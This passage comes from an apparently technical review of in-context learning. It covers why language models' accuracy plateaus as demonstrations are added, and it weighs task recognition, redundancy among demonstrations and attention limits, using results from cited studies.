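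Min and colleagues next tested which parts of a demonstration do matter. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of their settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input in the usual way, but by at most 2 points when the model instead scored how well each label predicted the input. Models shown only inputs or only labels performed about as poorly as with no demonstrations, or worse. Performance depended on the kind of text, the set of labels and the format of the pairs.

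All of these are easy to pick up from a few lines. In the same experiments, performance improved little beyond eight demonstrations, whether the labels were correct or random. Min and colleagues suggest that a large labelled dataset mainly helps a model learn which input goes with which label. If the model already learned that link in pre-training, more examples add little.

Some losses were much larger than the averages. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, lost nearly 14 points with random labels on a dataset of phrases from financial news, and nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. Random labels are also a mild test with two classes, because half of them are right by chance and the labels never consistently follow a different rule. Later models do respond to labels that are consistently flipped or arbitrary.

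### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that Min and colleagues' experiment had left mixed. Task recognition means using demonstrations to identify a task the model already knows. It needs the inputs and the labels, but it does not matter which label stands beside which input. Task learning means acquiring from the demonstrations a link between inputs and labels that the model did not have. To tell them apart, Pan and colleagues ran the same datasets with three kinds of labels:

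| Labels | A possible demonstration | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | A warm, funny film → positive | recognition and learning |
| Random | A warm, funny film → negative | recognition |
| Abstract | A warm, funny film → 1 | learning |

The prompts with abstract labels had no wording that described the task, and each prompt used a new assignment of numbers to classes, so 1 might mean "positive" in one prompt and "negative" in the next. The reassignment matters because models have associations with numbers too, and tend to link 0 with "negative".

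Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets, using up to 32 demonstrations. With random labels, accuracy stayed largely flat as they added demonstrations or used larger models. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance, and the smallest OPT model scored about 5 points above. Task recognition thus appears early and soon stops improving, as we would expect if demonstrations only identify a task the model already knows.

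With abstract labels, small models' accuracy stayed roughly the same regardless of the number of demonstrations. Larger models' accuracy rose with more demonstrations, and it rose more steeply the larger the model. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with abstract labels as with gold labels. LLaMA-65B also improved with more demonstrations but did not match its accuracy with gold labels.

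Correct and random labels gave nearly equal accuracy partly because the models were small. Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used 16 demonstrations and models with at most 13 billion weights. In Pan and colleagues' larger models, accuracy kept improving with correct labels but not with random ones. For those models, task identification can explain where accuracy with random labels levels off, but not the additional gain from correct labels.

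It is less clear how much the models learned from the abstract labels. A model that works out that 1 means "positive" has learned a new name for a class, but it can still sort the reviews using what it already knows about sentiment. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an advanced form of task recognition. The abstract-label curves were flatter on natural language inference than on sentiment analysis, which suggests that the models found a mapping harder to learn when the underlying judgement was hard.

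Later work found signs of the same division inside models. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, examined Llama 3, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 34 billion weights, using eight demonstrations per prompt. They found one group of attention heads that moves the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, and another that moves it towards the correct label within that set. The two groups overlap little. However, a head belongs to the second group if it favours the correct label, and with ordinary labels that tendency could come from pre-training as well as from the demonstrations.

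The two abilities can compete during pre-training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, repeated the random-label and abstract-label tests on models saved at different points in training. Often one ability improved while the other got worse, and models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at in-context learning (correlation −0.59, from a small number of models). If both scores measured a single skill, they should have risen and fallen together more often.

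### Knowledge tasks and categorisation tasks

The two abilities produce clearly different curves. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, gave LLaMA-7B two tasks. In the knowledge task, the model had to name the capital of a country. In the categorisation task, it had to answer 0 for a string of fewer than six random characters and 1 for a longer one, a cut-off it could not have learned in pre-training.

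One demonstration raised accuracy on the capitals from 0 to 70 percent, and later ones brought only small improvements. Without demonstrations, the prompt contained just a country and an arrow, which did not show what the user wanted, so the score of 0 does not mean that the model knew no capitals. On the strings, accuracy rose gradually and passed 80 percent only with more than seven demonstrations, although guessing would have given 50 percent.

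Zheng and colleagues also tried to transfer the task between prompts by copying the model's internal vector at the last position of a prompt with demonstrations into a prompt without any. For the capitals, a vector from a prompt with three or more demonstrations gave about the same accuracy as the demonstrations themselves. For the strings, accuracy stayed near chance and recovered only when they copied the vectors at the answers of all the demonstrations. Apparently, a single vector could identify the capitals task, but the rule for the strings remained spread over the examples that defined it.

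A slow rise is compatible with identification. Suppose a model already has the idea of sorting strings by length and only needs to find which of the nine possible cut-offs between lengths 1 and 10 applies. A five-character string labelled 0 rules out four of them, while a one-character string labelled 0 rules out none. Random demonstrations would then identify the rule slowly, because many would rule out few cut-offs. The experiment shows that tasks differ greatly in how many demonstrations they need, but whether the model learned a rule or selected one depends on what counts as a rule it already had.

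### When the model does not recognise the task

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, argue that how demonstrations work depends on whether the model recognises the task and whether any demonstration is similar to the query. They tested eight models with 1.6 to 40 billion parameters. To measure recognition, they translated the model's internal vectors at a demonstration's label into vocabulary words and checked how high a word for the task ranked. In a prompt that paired countries with their capitals, the word "capital" ranked first in one of the middle layers. When they replaced Paris and Berlin with "bar" and "foo", "capital" ranked far lower.

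The four combinations led to different behaviour:

| | A similar demonstration is present | No demonstration is similar |
|---|---|---|
| **Task recognised** | The model uses its task knowledge, and the similar demonstration's label where that knowledge falls short | The model uses its task knowledge, and one demonstration brings most of the gain |
| **Task not recognised** | The model copies the similar demonstration's label | The model tends to repeat the first demonstration's label |

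When the models recognised the task but no demonstration was similar to the test input, as in the capitals and film-review sentiment tasks, one demonstration worked much better than a written instruction alone, and adding more helped very little. This is the early plateau expected if demonstrations only identify a task the model already knows.

The models did not recognise the task in the question dataset TREC or in a dataset of emotions in conversations. For these datasets, Zhao and colleagues placed the query itself, with a wrong label, among 12 demonstrations. The models mostly gave that wrong label, and the largest did so almost every time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models copy labels from similar demonstrations when they don't recognise the task. However, the test is extreme because an exact duplicate is much easier to find and copy than a sentence that merely resembles the query,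 and copying its label is reasonable when a model has no other information to use.

If the model copies from demonstrations, accuracy should keep rising for longer, because each new demonstration is another chance to include something similar to the query. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the two unrecognised tasks rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 1 to 6 to 12. This agrees with Bertsch and colleagues' suspicion that long prompts help for much the same reason as retrieval. Copying may also partly explain why their Llama-2 model needed 75 demonstrations on TREC, a dataset with only six classes. An instruction can help too. When Zhao and colleagues added a description of the task to a TREC prompt, the word "question" rose from far down the list to twelfth place, and one demonstration became much more effective.

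### What better demonstrations should do

If demonstrations only identify the task, choosing better ones should make accuracy plateau sooner but not higher. In the worked example, hundredfold evidence reduces the number of demonstrations needed by two and leaves accuracy at 85 percent. A model that identifies the task without demonstrations should gain nothing from them.

Newer models come close to fitting this view on mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, among others, on school and competition problems. Demonstrations with worked solutions seemed to help at first, but the scoring software took the last number in each output as the answer, and without demonstrations the models often marked their answer in another way. When Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring on the school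 problems, the stronger models did as well or better without demonstrations, given only an instruction to reason step by step, so the demonstrations had mostly taught them a format. Some of the early gain that Upasani and colleagues saw on the same school problems may have a similar cause.

Cheng and colleagues compared seven ways of selecting eight demonstrations, including random choice, similarity retrieval and methods that favour diversity or long solutions. These methods rarely beat a prompt without demonstrations, and the few gains were small enough to be noise. Demonstrations with solutions written by stronger models usually worked better than traditional demonstrations but were little or no better than having none. Replacing half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" barely changed accuracy in most settings.

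Older and weaker models (Llama-2-7B, Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-1B) did solve significantly more problems with demonstrations, even under the corrected scoring. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the worked solutions supplied reasoning steps that these models could not produce on their own. If so, the demonstrations added to what the models could do, rather than only identifying a task they already knew.

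Results from classification with many labels are harder to reconcile with the prediction. In Bertsch and colleagues' experiments on Banking77, the original Llama-2-7B did better with about 100 retrieved demonstrations than the long-window version did with 1,750 random ones. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, but better demonstrations seem to have made performance level off at a higher point, as well as sooner. A defender of the view could answer that the model has to identify 77 separate boundaries between kinds of bank question, and that the random demonstrations were not enough to identify them all. But if every boundary counts as part of the task, any gain from better demonstrations can count as better identification. The prediction can therefore test the view only when researchers know beforehand which tasks the model has learned, as Xie and colleagues did with the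 five concepts in their artificial text.

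## The view that later demonstrations repeat earlier ones

The second explanation of saturation looks for the cause in the demonstrations instead of the model. A new demonstration helps only if it rules out a rule that the earlier ones allowed. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, give an example:

```
Japan → Tokyo
France → Paris
USA →
```

The answer is Washington if the rule is "capital" and New York if it is "largest city", and both demonstrations fit both rules. A hundred more pairs like Egypt and Cairo, where the capital is also the largest city, would not help decide between them. The single pair of Australia and Sydney rules out "capital", because Sydney is Australia's largest city but not its capital.

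The version space is the set of rules that fit all the demonstrations so far. A new demonstration shrinks this set only if the rules in it disagree about the new input. When two rules agree on a demonstration, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the demonstration leaves their odds unchanged.

Japan and Peru have little in common, yet their pairs are redundant here, so a demonstration can look new without adding information. Whether the ambiguity matters also depends on the query. If the query were Italy, both rules would give Rome, so the model would be correct with either. If the remaining rules agree on 70 percent of queries and the model applies the wrong one, its accuracy stays at 70 percent no matter how many demonstrations of the same kind it receives.

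### What the demonstrations leave open in linear regression

This argument can be made exact for linear regression. The rule multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight and adds the results, so y = w · x. Each demonstration gives one equation for the d unknown weights. With fewer than d independent inputs (inputs that are not weighted sums of one another), infinitely many sets of weights fit the demonstrations. A standard choice is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits.

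To see what this solution gets right, split the true weights into two parts, w = u + v. The part u lies in the span of the inputs shown, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them, and v is perpendicular to all of them. For every demonstration,

> yᵢ = w · xᵢ = u · xᵢ + v · xᵢ = u · xᵢ

because v · xᵢ is zero. The labels therefore carry no information about v. Since |w|² = |u|² + |v|², the shortest vector that fits has v = 0, and the minimum-norm solution is u. Its error on a query x is v · x, which is zero whenever x lies in the span of the inputs shown.

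Suppose the rule is y = 2a + b, and the query is (1, 1), for which the right answer is 3.

| Demonstrations | Rules that fit | Prediction for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) → 2 | y = 2a + cb, for any c | 2 |
| (1, 0) → 2, (2, 0) → 4, (3, 0) → 6 | y = 2a + cb, for any c | 2 |
| the same three and (0, 1) → 1 | y = 2a + b | 3 |

However many multiples of (1, 0) the prompt contains, the prediction stays at 2. One demonstration at (0, 1) corrects it.

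Ridge regression, which *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) studies alongside ordinary least squares, also sets any component of w outside the span to zero. It adds a penalty proportional to |w|² to the squared error on the demonstrations, and a component outside the span would increase the penalty without improving the fit.

If the inputs and the true weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error after k demonstrations is d − k. Each random demonstration therefore removes the same amount of error until none is left at k = d. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) uses a related model to compare demonstrations with written descriptions of the task. In an example with five weights, a precise description of three is worth about 3 demonstrations on its own, because nearly all the error comes from the two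 it leaves out. After 100 demonstrations, which give information about all five weights, the same description is worth 44 demonstrations. The value of a piece of information therefore depends heavily on what else is in the prompt.

The result changes slightly when labels contain random errors, because demonstrations beyond the first d still help by averaging out those errors. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer can reach the best possible rate, at which the extra error from noise shrinks roughly as dσ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

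### Transformers that behave like this solution

These results show what a transformer could compute, and Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) tested what a trained one does in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They trained a small transformer from scratch on prompts made from random linear rules with 20 input numbers and no text. Its error was close to that of minimum-norm least squares at every number of demonstrations they tried. With 20 demonstrations, where least squares makes no error, the transformer's squared error (divided by 20) was 0.02, and with 40 it was 0.0006.

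Garg and colleagues also measured how the prediction changed when they changed the query slightly, which shows the direction of the weights the transformer is in effect using. With fewer than 20 demonstrations, this direction almost perfectly matched the projection of the true weights onto the span of the inputs, which is the part of the rule that the demonstrations determine. The transformer wasn't recalling a rule from training, because even the best of the 32 million rules it had seen would have given an error of about 0.2.

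*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) also trained transformers to output the least-squares estimate, and found that some mainly used a method its authors had worked out by hand. But simple regression has only one input variable, so it does not test what happens when the demonstrations don't cover every input direction.

These networks were trained only on regression problems. When the demonstrations leave part of the task undetermined, the minimum-norm solution sets that part to zero, but a language model can fill it in with task knowledge. For example, it may infer that a prompt about Tokyo and Paris is about capitals, and if that is right, the redundancy of the demonstrations does not hurt the answer. The regression results are therefore better evidence about the information in a prompt than about how a language model will answer when information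 is missing.

Longer reasoning does not supply the missing information either, at least in theory. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses models that refine an answer over several steps. With too few demonstrations, the error levels off above zero no matter how many steps the model takes.

### A plateau at 16 demonstrations

In *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation*, Dutta, Ansari and Das (2025) trained a transformer on linear rules with 16 input numbers and slightly noisy answers, then tested it with 1 to 32 demonstrations. Its error fell sharply up to 16 demonstrations and then flattened.

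The redundancy argument predicts this, because 16 random inputs almost always span all 16 directions. Later demonstrations could only average out the noise, which was small. With 32 demonstrations, the formula dσ²/k gives a remaining extra error of about 0.001, compared with about 16 for a model that always answers zero, so any further improvement would be too small to see on an ordinary plot.

Dutta and colleagues explain the plateau differently. They mainly study how language models handle partially ordered relations, such as "less than" and "divides". These relations are transitive, so if a is less than b and b is less than c, then a is less than c. They tested seven models, including Llama 3 with eight billion weights and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on up to 150 demonstrations. On "less than", the performance of Llama 3 and Mathstral was flat after about 115 demonstrations. On "divides", GPT-3.5 Turbo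 improved up to about 40 demonstrations and then levelled off.

They offer a theorem to account for both sets of results. If attention used its raw scores without the softmax, the demonstrations would affect the query in the same way as adding this matrix to the model's weights:

> ΔW = Σ (V xᵢ)(K xᵢ)ᵀ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of a demonstration token, and V and K are matrices the model learned in training. Each term has rank 1, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. The rank of the sum cannot exceed the embedding dimension, which is the number of entries in each embedding. Dutta and colleagues conclude that once the number of demonstrations passes this dimension, further ones add no information.

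The regression experiment does not support that conclusion, because 16 is the number of inputs in the task. The transformer's embeddings had 64 entries, so the theorem would place the limit at 64, well beyond the 32 demonstrations in the experiment. Garg and colleagues' transformer had 256-entry embeddings, and its error was almost zero after 40 demonstrations of a task with 20 inputs. In both experiments, the number of inputs was the relevant dimension.

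The theorem fits the language models no better. Llama 3 represents each token with 4,096 numbers, yet its curve was flat after about 115 demonstrations. Even if every token counts separately, the demonstrations are short comparisons, and 115 of them contain far fewer than 4,096 tokens.

The proof also wrongly assumes that if a new embedding is a weighted sum of earlier ones, the matrix it adds is a weighted sum of the earlier matrices. The embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are a counterexample when V and K leave them unchanged. The first two each produce a matrix with a single 1 on the diagonal. The third produces a matrix of four 1s, which can't be a weighted sum of the first two because their off-diagonal entries are all zero. Even if the rank of ΔW were limited, ΔW could still improve. A 1×1 matrix has a rank of at most 1, but its entry can keep moving towards the right value as demonstrations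 accumulate.

The prompts may explain the language-model curves more simply. In the "less than" prompts, every demonstration is a true statement about neighbouring numbers, such as 1 < 2 or 2 < 3. There are no false statements or pairs of distant numbers, and the instructions already describe the relation, so the 115th demonstration adds very little to the 114th. Dutta and colleagues also plot a cumulative average of accuracy, which moves less with each new result, so their curves would tend to flatten even if accuracy on the longest prompts were still changing.

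### Ambiguous and identifying demonstrations

Tong and colleagues tested the redundancy argument more directly by changing the demonstrations while keeping their number fixed. In one task the model had to name the sport associated with a country, and in the other a person associated with a company, such as its founder. For each task they built two pools of ten demonstrations: an "ambiguous" pool, whose pairs could be explained by several rules, and an "identifying" pool, whose pairs pointed to one rule, for example because the sport was a distinctive national or traditional one.

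They drew 2, 4 or 8 demonstrations from a single pool for each prompt and used the same list of test queries for every pool. For each task and pool, they ran 100 prompts with each of five random seeds, spread across the three demonstration counts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with ambiguous demonstrations, the percentage with identifying demonstrations, and the gap in percentage points. The two models are versions of Qwen3 with 30 and 235 billion weights.

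| Task | Model | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 30B | 12.2 / 17.6 (5.4) | 15.1 / 41.0 (25.9) | 16.4 / 55.9 (39.5) |
| Sports | 235B | 26.5 / 42.1 (15.6) | 26.7 / 54.2 (27.5) | 20.2 / 60.2 (40.0) |
| People | 30B | 73.5 / 90.8 (17.3) | 77.5 / 95.0 (17.5) | 82.0 / 99.0 (17.0) |
| People | 235B | 71.3 / 94.0 (22.7) | 70.8 / 93.1 (22.3) | 64.8 / 84.5 (19.7) |

On the sports task, accuracy rose steeply with more identifying demonstrations but stayed low and roughly flat with ambiguous ones. The larger model levelled off at about 25 percent after two ambiguous demonstrations, but did much better with eight identifying ones. Its plateau with ambiguous demonstrations is therefore not evidence that demonstrations in general stop helping after two.

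The gap widened as k grew only on the sports task, although Tong and colleagues write that it generally widens. On the people task, it stayed about the same for the smaller model and narrowed slightly for the larger one. The larger model also did worse with eight identifying demonstrations than with four, which the redundancy argument does not explain.

A prompt with eight demonstrations uses most of a pool of ten, so the results describe only a few particular sets of examples. The two pools also contain different pairs. The model may have learned some of them better than others, or the ambiguous pairs may lead it to a rule that the test answers do not follow, rather than just leaving the rule unclear.

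Tong, Zeng and Zhang first reported the experiment in March 2026 and reprinted its figures that October in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026). The later paper adds a test in which they control exactly how informative the demonstrations are.

In this test, small transformers must work out whether the demonstrations show addition, subtraction or multiplication of two numbers modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). The right answer is always addition. The input (0, 0) gives 0 under all three operations, so it can't be used to tell them apart. For 242 of the 289 possible inputs, each operation gives a different result. Tong and colleagues varied the share of demonstrations that used these identifying inputs, and used (0, 0) for the rest. They also made 5 percent of the answers wrong. On average, an identifying demonstration multiplied the odds of addition against either other operation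 by about 220.

They trained five transformers, and the table shows how often these chose the wrong operation, in percent.

| Share of identifying demonstrations | k = 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55.8 | 45.2 | 28.7 | 13.2 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 43.8 | 25.3 | 10.7 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 18.3 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Prompts with eight demonstrations, all identifying, worked better than prompts with 32 demonstrations, of which an average of eight were identifying. Part of the difference arises because the number of identifying demonstrations in a mixed prompt varies by chance, and prompts with very few do badly. The repeated copies of (0, 0) may also have interfered with the other demonstrations.

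Even with the best demonstrations, the transformers did not use all the evidence. After one identifying demonstration, an ideal Bayesian reasoner would put about 4 percent of its probability on the wrong operations, while the transformers were wrong about half the time. Redundancy explains why the mixed prompts were slower, but not why the transformers did worse than the ideal reasoner.

### Why nearly alike inputs are the hard case

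In the examples so far, a single well-chosen demonstration can settle the question. This is much harder when inputs from different classes are nearly alike, as in the transcripts Su and colleagues study, where everyone describes the same picture. The transcripts share most of their content across classes, and the differences between classes are small and easily mistaken for noise.

The regression example can show how much harder it is. Keep the rule y = 2a + b, but let a be 1 in every input, so that it stands for the shared content, and let b be either 0.1 or −0.1, so that it stands for the difference between classes. Without noise, one demonstration of each kind would determine both weights. Now suppose each label contains a random error with standard deviation σ. After k demonstrations, half of each kind, the typical error in the estimated weight on b is

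> σ / (s × √k)

where s is the size of b. With σ = 0.1, s = 0.1 and k = 4, this is 0.5, or half the true weight of 1. The typical error in the weight on a is only 0.05. If b had been 1 or −1, four demonstrations would have estimated its weight just as precisely. With 0.1 and −0.1, that precision takes 400. Halving the difference between the classes quadruples the number of demonstrations needed.

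Real texts also have many features unrelated to the label. Suppose there are 1,000, each present in a random half of the texts. With six demonstrations, about 16 will match the labels perfectly by chance. With 20 demonstrations, a perfect match by chance is very unlikely, so a feature that always goes with the label would stand out. But a subtle difference rarely goes with the label every time. If the relevant feature matches 12 of the 20 labels, about 250 irrelevant ones will match at least as many. More demonstrations help, but so slowly that the curve can look flat long before the model has found the difference.

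Language models may settle on irrelevant features even when the demonstrations are enough to rule them out. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters either 100 or 200 demonstrations of a hidden rule, and checked that only one rule fitted each set. Each input listed several attributes as low, medium or high, and the rule depended on only some of them. The models often predicted new labels accurately but did poorly when asked to state the rule. They tended to include irrelevant attributes and incorrect levels.

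Telling the models both the relevant attributes and their correct levels helped a great deal. Training them to state such rules also helped, even on types of rule they had not been trained on, so the demonstrations contained information that the untrained models had not extracted. However, stating a rule is a different skill from applying it, and the accurate predictions show that the models were using much of the information even when they could not describe it correctly.

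### What a better-composed set should do

If redundancy causes the plateau, a better-composed set should raise accuracy at a fixed k. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind should do little, while replacing a few with ones that rule out the remaining alternatives should help. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) builds a selection method on this idea. It chooses demonstrations one at a time and credits each candidate only for topics that the earlier choices have not covered:

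> credit = coverage with the candidate − coverage without it

A second demonstration on the same topic therefore earns little credit, however closely it resembles the query.

The sports results fit the prediction, with a gain of about 40 points at k = 8. Results on turning questions into database queries also show that composition matters, though for a different reason. In *Learning Metadata-Agnostic Representations for Text-to-SQL In-Context Example Selection*, Mai, Tal and Mohamed (2024) trained an encoder to match questions by the structure of the database query they require instead of by subject. Given eight random demonstrations, Claude 2.1, a model from 2023, produced a query with the right result 72.2 percent of the time. This rose to 73.5 percent with demonstrations selected by a general-purpose encoder and 80.8 percent with those selected by the new encoder. For Llama 3 with 70 billion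 weights, the figures were 79.0, 81.5 and 82.2 percent.

The new encoder chose more relevant demonstrations, but these were not necessarily less repetitive. Accuracy still levelled off as Mai and colleagues added more of them. They suggest that each new demonstration added less information, but they did not test this, for instance by adding different kinds of demonstrations after accuracy levelled off.

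A gain in accuracy with the same number of demonstrations is consistent with both this view and the view that demonstrations only identify a known task. In Tong and colleagues' theory, which combines the two, demonstrations identify a task from pre-training, and redundant ones do so slowly or not at all. If demonstrations only identify a task, better ones should make accuracy level off sooner but not higher. If they also have to supply part of the rule, better ones should raise the plateau too. The sports experiment does not show which is true, because accuracy with identifying demonstrations was still rising at eight, the largest number tested.

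## The view that the model cannot use every demonstration it is shown

The third explanation of saturation is that the model cannot use every demonstration it is shown. This is hard to establish because an experimenter has to show both that the prompt contains useful information and that the model is not using it. Some researchers have looked for such a limit inside the model. Others have given the same examples to a different kind of learner to see whether it learns more from them.

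### How a label reaches the answer

The most detailed account of how a model processes demonstrations comes from Gao and Gao, who studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without instruction tuning. They built pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one place, such as a single sentence or the labels. They used activation patching, which means they ran the model on both prompts, copied an internal vector from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. If copying the vector from one component reproduces most of the difference between the two prompts' answers, that difference must pass through the component. Gao and Gao also disabled groups of attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and compared the result with disabling random heads from the same layers.

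Each answer's score is its margin, the natural logarithm of the odds of the right label against the wrong one. A margin of 0 nats means even odds, and 2 nats means odds of about seven to one.

Suppose a prompt labels complaints "bar" and compliments "foo". The vector at "bar" then holds both the label and the fact that it followed a complaint. An attention head computes a key and a value from the vector at each position. The key helps set the position's score, and the value is what the head copies if the score is high. Gao and Gao found that swapping the two labels throughout a prompt acted through the values, while replacing a sentence with one of the other class acted through the keys. The sentence's class therefore determines which labels a head attends to, and the head copies the labels themselves.

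About ninety upper-layer heads, which Gao and Gao call "readers", match the query's class against these keys. No single reader is essential. In Qwen, disabling the most important one lowers the margin by only 0.09 nats, but disabling twenty readers together lowers it by 0.74. Disabling twenty random heads has almost no effect.

The reader heads attend more to the labels when at least one label has appeared twice. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to read must still put its attention somewhere, and these heads put it on the first position in the prompt. Heads in the early layers detect a repeated label, and the resulting signal lowers the score of the first position, which frees attention for the labels. In prompts with four demonstrations, one reader head in Qwen gave 91 percent of its attention to the first position when all four labels were different, and 21 percent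 when two labels appeared twice each.

With one demonstration per class, the model retrieved the right label about 20 percent of the time, presumably because it often gave no label. This rose to 60 to 80 percent with two demonstrations per class and 96 percent with six. Some of the steep early rise in accuracy may come from seeing a label a second time, rather than from anything new in the sentence beside it. The effect of repetition is weaker in Llama, which gave a label on 67 percent of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10 percent for Qwen.

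Gao and Gao also trained small transformers from scratch on a synthetic version of the task. The repeat signal appeared only when they made unrepeated labels useless for predicting the answer. Pre-trained models may have learned it for a similar reason, since most text contains no demonstrations and copying a word after every arrow would usually be a mistake.

Another two dozen heads in Qwen work against the most recent label, offsetting the readers' bias toward later demonstrations. Disabling these heads nearly tripled the margin, raising it by 1.39 nats, but the model then tended to favour whichever label came last. Even with every head active, reordering twelve demonstrations changed the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts.

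### A roughly fixed share of attention

Take a prompt with N demonstrations, n of which belong to the query's class. Gao and Gao write the share of a reader's attention that goes to the matching labels as

> m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c)

L is how much higher a matching label scores than a non-matching one, and c is the combined weight of the first position and everything else in the prompt. This is just the softmax with similar positions grouped together. Experiments need to test whether a head keeps the same L and c when the prompt changes.

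In prompts of twelve demonstrations, Gao and Gao varied the number of classes from two to six, so the number of demonstrations that matched the query fell from six to two. The fitted formula came within 0.1 of the measured share of attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. With the same constants, it also predicted attention fairly well in prompts with one demonstration per class, with median errors of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

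The formula failed on prompts with 18 demonstrations. The median error rose to 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and more than 90 percent of heads gave the matching labels less attention than predicted. For example, if e^L is 4 and c is 30, the formula predicts a share of 24/60, or 0.40, for six matching labels out of twelve, and 36/75, or 0.48, for nine out of 18. But one of the readers that Gao and Gao measured gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine, so the average for each label fell from 0.030 to 0.021.

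A longer prompt also contains more non-label words, which would increase c and reduce the predicted share. But they would reduce the first position's share too, and that share stayed at 0.34 to 0.36 at both prompt lengths in the most selective readers in Qwen. Gao and Gao conclude that each head has a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, and that adding demonstrations splits it more ways. They do not know why the amount stays fixed.

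A fixed attention budget would help to explain a plateau. If nine demonstrations labelled "foo" receive the same total attention as six, the head copies about the same amount of "foo" into the answer. Accuracy would not necessarily decline, and it could even keep improving slowly, because one odd sentence or wrong label has less effect on an average over nine demonstrations. But a demonstration that is more useful for this query than the others in its class would have less influence. If the head scores all the matching labels alike, that demonstration loses about 30 percent of its weight when the number of matches goes from six to nine.

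Redundant demonstrations could produce the same plateau, so the finding does not show that the model leaves useful information unused. In these prompts, all demonstrations of a class share a label, and the model recognises the class easily, so a ninth demonstration adds little to the first eight. Accuracy was also already 96 percent with six demonstrations per class, which left little room for improvement. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to use demonstrations that share a class but contribute different information, and test whether the heads pick up the difference.

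It is also unclear how far the result extends. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of heads in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, but they measured the budget only up to 18 demonstrations and six classes. On a task with 77 or 151 classes, a new demonstration may add a class missing from the prompt, which could still help even if the budget for each class is fixed.

### What the stored classes imply for choosing demonstrations

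In Gao and Gao's experiments, swapping a sentence for another of the same class barely affected the answer (0.08 nats, 95 percent interval −0.07 to 0.23). This suggests that variety within a class may matter little once the model recognises the class. If only a sentence's class affects the answer, ten varied complaints should work about as well as ten similar ones.

The experiment supports this only when one sentence is replaced at a time and the classes are easy to tell apart, such as animals and food or English and Spanish. Variety could still matter when the demonstrations have to show which difference determines the label. If every complaint in a prompt is about restaurants and every compliment is about films, the model could store the subject instead of the sentiment. Adding a complaint about a film would increase the variety within a class and show that the label depends on sentiment.

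The other inference is that adding demonstrations would not help if the model's internal vectors do not distinguish the two classes, because the stored keys could not distinguish them either. Gao and Gao found several rules that their models never learned from the prompt, including whether a word has an even number of some feature (parity) and what its third letter is. A linear classifier could not read the class from the model's internal vector at the query for any of these rules, though it could for topic, sentiment and language, which the models did learn.

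Gao and Gao then manually added a class signal to the model, both at the labels and at the query. Accuracy on the parity task rose from 50 to 71 percent. Strengthening the repeat signal instead made no difference, so the model was not failing because it ignored the labels. Because Gao and Gao supplied the query's class themselves, the result shows that the later heads can use a class signal once there is one, but not that more or better demonstrations could have produced it. The link between what the model represents and what it learns from the prompt is also only a correlation. Gao and Gao suggest using this link for a quick check before writing a prompt, by training a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors to see whether it can tell the classes apart.

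The curve would be flat at chance level from the start for a class that the model does not represent. If the model represents the class weakly, the keys would separate some of the sentences. Averaging over more demonstrations might help in that case, but Gao and Gao did not measure how the strength of the representation affects the shape of the curve.

### Training on the same examples

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) compares prompting with training the weights on the same examples. The model is Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. Each of the six tasks turns one word or number into another: antonyms, capitals, past tenses, French translations, doubling a number and adding seven to it. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

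| Examples | In the prompt | Training all weights | LoRA | Rank-1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 77.3 |
| 8 | 85.1 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 85.2 |
| 16 | 89.3 | 86.3 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| 32 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 88.6 |

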